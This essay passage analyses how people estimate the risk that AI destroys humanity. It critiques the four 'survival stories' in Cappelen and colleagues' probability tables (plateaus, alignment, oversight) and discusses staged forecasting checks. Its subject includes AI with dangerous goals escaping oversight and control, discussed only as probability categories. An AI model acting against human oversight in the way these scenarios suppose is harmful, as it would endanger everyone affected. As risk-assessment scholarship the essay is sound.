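*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years, which it calls survival stories. "Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of human autonomy. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. With alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us. With oversight, its goals are dangerous, but people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have them.

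They hope this will shift the burden of explanation towards optimists, who need a story too, even if stories of doom sound speculative. Each of the four optimistic stories has problems. A ban, for example, would have to hold for thousands of years while every country was tempted to break it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They work through several sets of invented figures:

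| Chance that each story saves us | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

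The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because the pessimist gives each of the four failures nine times the probability. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist puts the chance of *survival* 6,561 times higher. The optimist gives survival 99.99 per cent and the pessimist 34 per cent, a ratio of about three. They make another small slip with a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent. The chance of destruction then runs from 32 to 81 per cent, but they give the lower figure as 24.

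The disagreement is still enormous, and they use it to argue that only someone very confident in the survival stories can dismiss the danger. If the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving us, alignment and oversight must have at least a 75 per cent chance between them to keep the risk of destruction no higher than 5 per cent. The calculation is right, although 75 per cent may not strike everyone as very confident.

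Starting from survival doesn't remove the bias that Yudkowsky describes. Catastrophe still requires every survival story to fail, as it requires every stage to go wrong for Carlsmith. Giving each of four stories a 50 per cent chance of failing therefore makes the chance of catastrophe 1 in 16, and a fifth story would lower it again. Conditioning too weakly on the earlier failures also still makes doom look less likely. A reader who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist are equally likely to be right should put the chance of destruction at about 33 per cent. If she instead averages their answers for each story, she gets 50 per cent four times, which makes the chance of destruction only 6 per cent.

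Ignoring alternatives, however, biases the two estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound because catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. Cappelen and colleagues count every future outside their four survival stories as destruction, so their figure is an upper bound if humanity could survive in some other way. They mention this and leave "other survival stories" as an exercise for the reader.

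If something else would save humanity with probability s after all four stories had failed, the chance of destruction is the original estimate multiplied by 1 − s. With s at 20 per cent, the pessimist's 66 per cent becomes 52, and the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent becomes 5. The moderate optimist's figure would fall below 1 per cent only if s were above 84 per cent, which is a lot to expect of an unnamed story when AI is extremely powerful, dangerous and out of control. Cappelen and colleagues name some candidates, such as several hostile AI systems holding one another in check, but treat most of them as special cases of alignment or oversight. They are probably right that such stories can't justify the strong optimist's figure, but the stories could easily lower everyone else's by a fifth or more.

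Dangerous goals might also lead to conflict without destruction. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that nation states also favour some people and come into serious conflict with others, but that this alone gives us little reason to expect states to destroy humanity. Svarc thinks Cappelen and colleagues need to describe how conflict would end in destruction, and that they haven't shown that 90 per cent confidence in alignment is unreasonable. If we give alignment a probability of 90 per cent and each of the other stories 50 per cent, the chance of destruction is 1.25 per cent. So a good argument about alignment could matter far more than a list of extra stories.

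### Checking an estimate

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplies five chances of failure and gets a 2.6 per cent risk of extinction or permanent loss of control. Two of the five come from assuming a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training will align AI and, if it doesn't, a 70 per cent chance that better methods will. The blogger says that these probabilities are conditional, but Harms replies that saying so isn't enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be hard, which is a reason to think the better methods are less likely to work. Cutting their chance of success to 40 per cent doubles the total risk to about 5 per cent.

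At each stage, a forecaster should ask what would most likely explain the success of the earlier stages. If the answer is a single fact, such as "alignment is hard" or "Trump is a strong candidate", she can calculate the probability of the whole chain once assuming the fact is true and once assuming it is false, then average the two results. Averaging each stage first would lose the connection between the stages. Similarly, each member of a group should multiply their own answers before the group takes a median.

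It also helps to write down a direct estimate before splitting the question. If the direct estimate is 15 per cent and the product of the stages is 3 per cent, the experiments on conjunctions suggest that the direct estimate may be too high, and Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the product may be too low. The forecaster should look for the stage that explains the difference. She may have forgotten a necessary step when she made the direct estimate, or given 70 per cent to a stage she is nearly sure of because 95 sounded arrogant. Averaging the two figures without checking would hide the source of the difference.

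Soares advises listing the requirements for each side and reconciling the two lists. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent for catastrophe and also finds Soares's 22.5 per cent for his three conditions reasonable. If we ignore other kinds of catastrophe, survival has a probability of 95 per cent, and at most 22.5 points of that can come from futures that meet all three conditions. These figures imply about a 94 per cent chance that humanity survives when at least one condition fails, so either she doesn't think the conditions are necessary or her 5 per cent is too low.

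Another useful test is to change the length of the stages, because assuming a fixed risk for each one is as suspect here as it was for generations of AI+. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which makes disaster 63 per cent likely over the century. If the same 99 per cent applied to each decade instead, disaster would be only 10 per cent likely.

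Nobody knows how much these checks improve forecasts. Kaufman asked for more examples of staged estimates that had succeeded or failed, and a forecasting contest could supply them. Organisers could ask half the entrants for direct answers and half for staged answers to questions that will resolve within a year, then score both. If the staged answers were consistently too low, forecasters could correct for it. A correction based on elections and product launches might not suit AI, but it would be better than relying on two examples, Trump's nomination and one man's estimate for cryonics.
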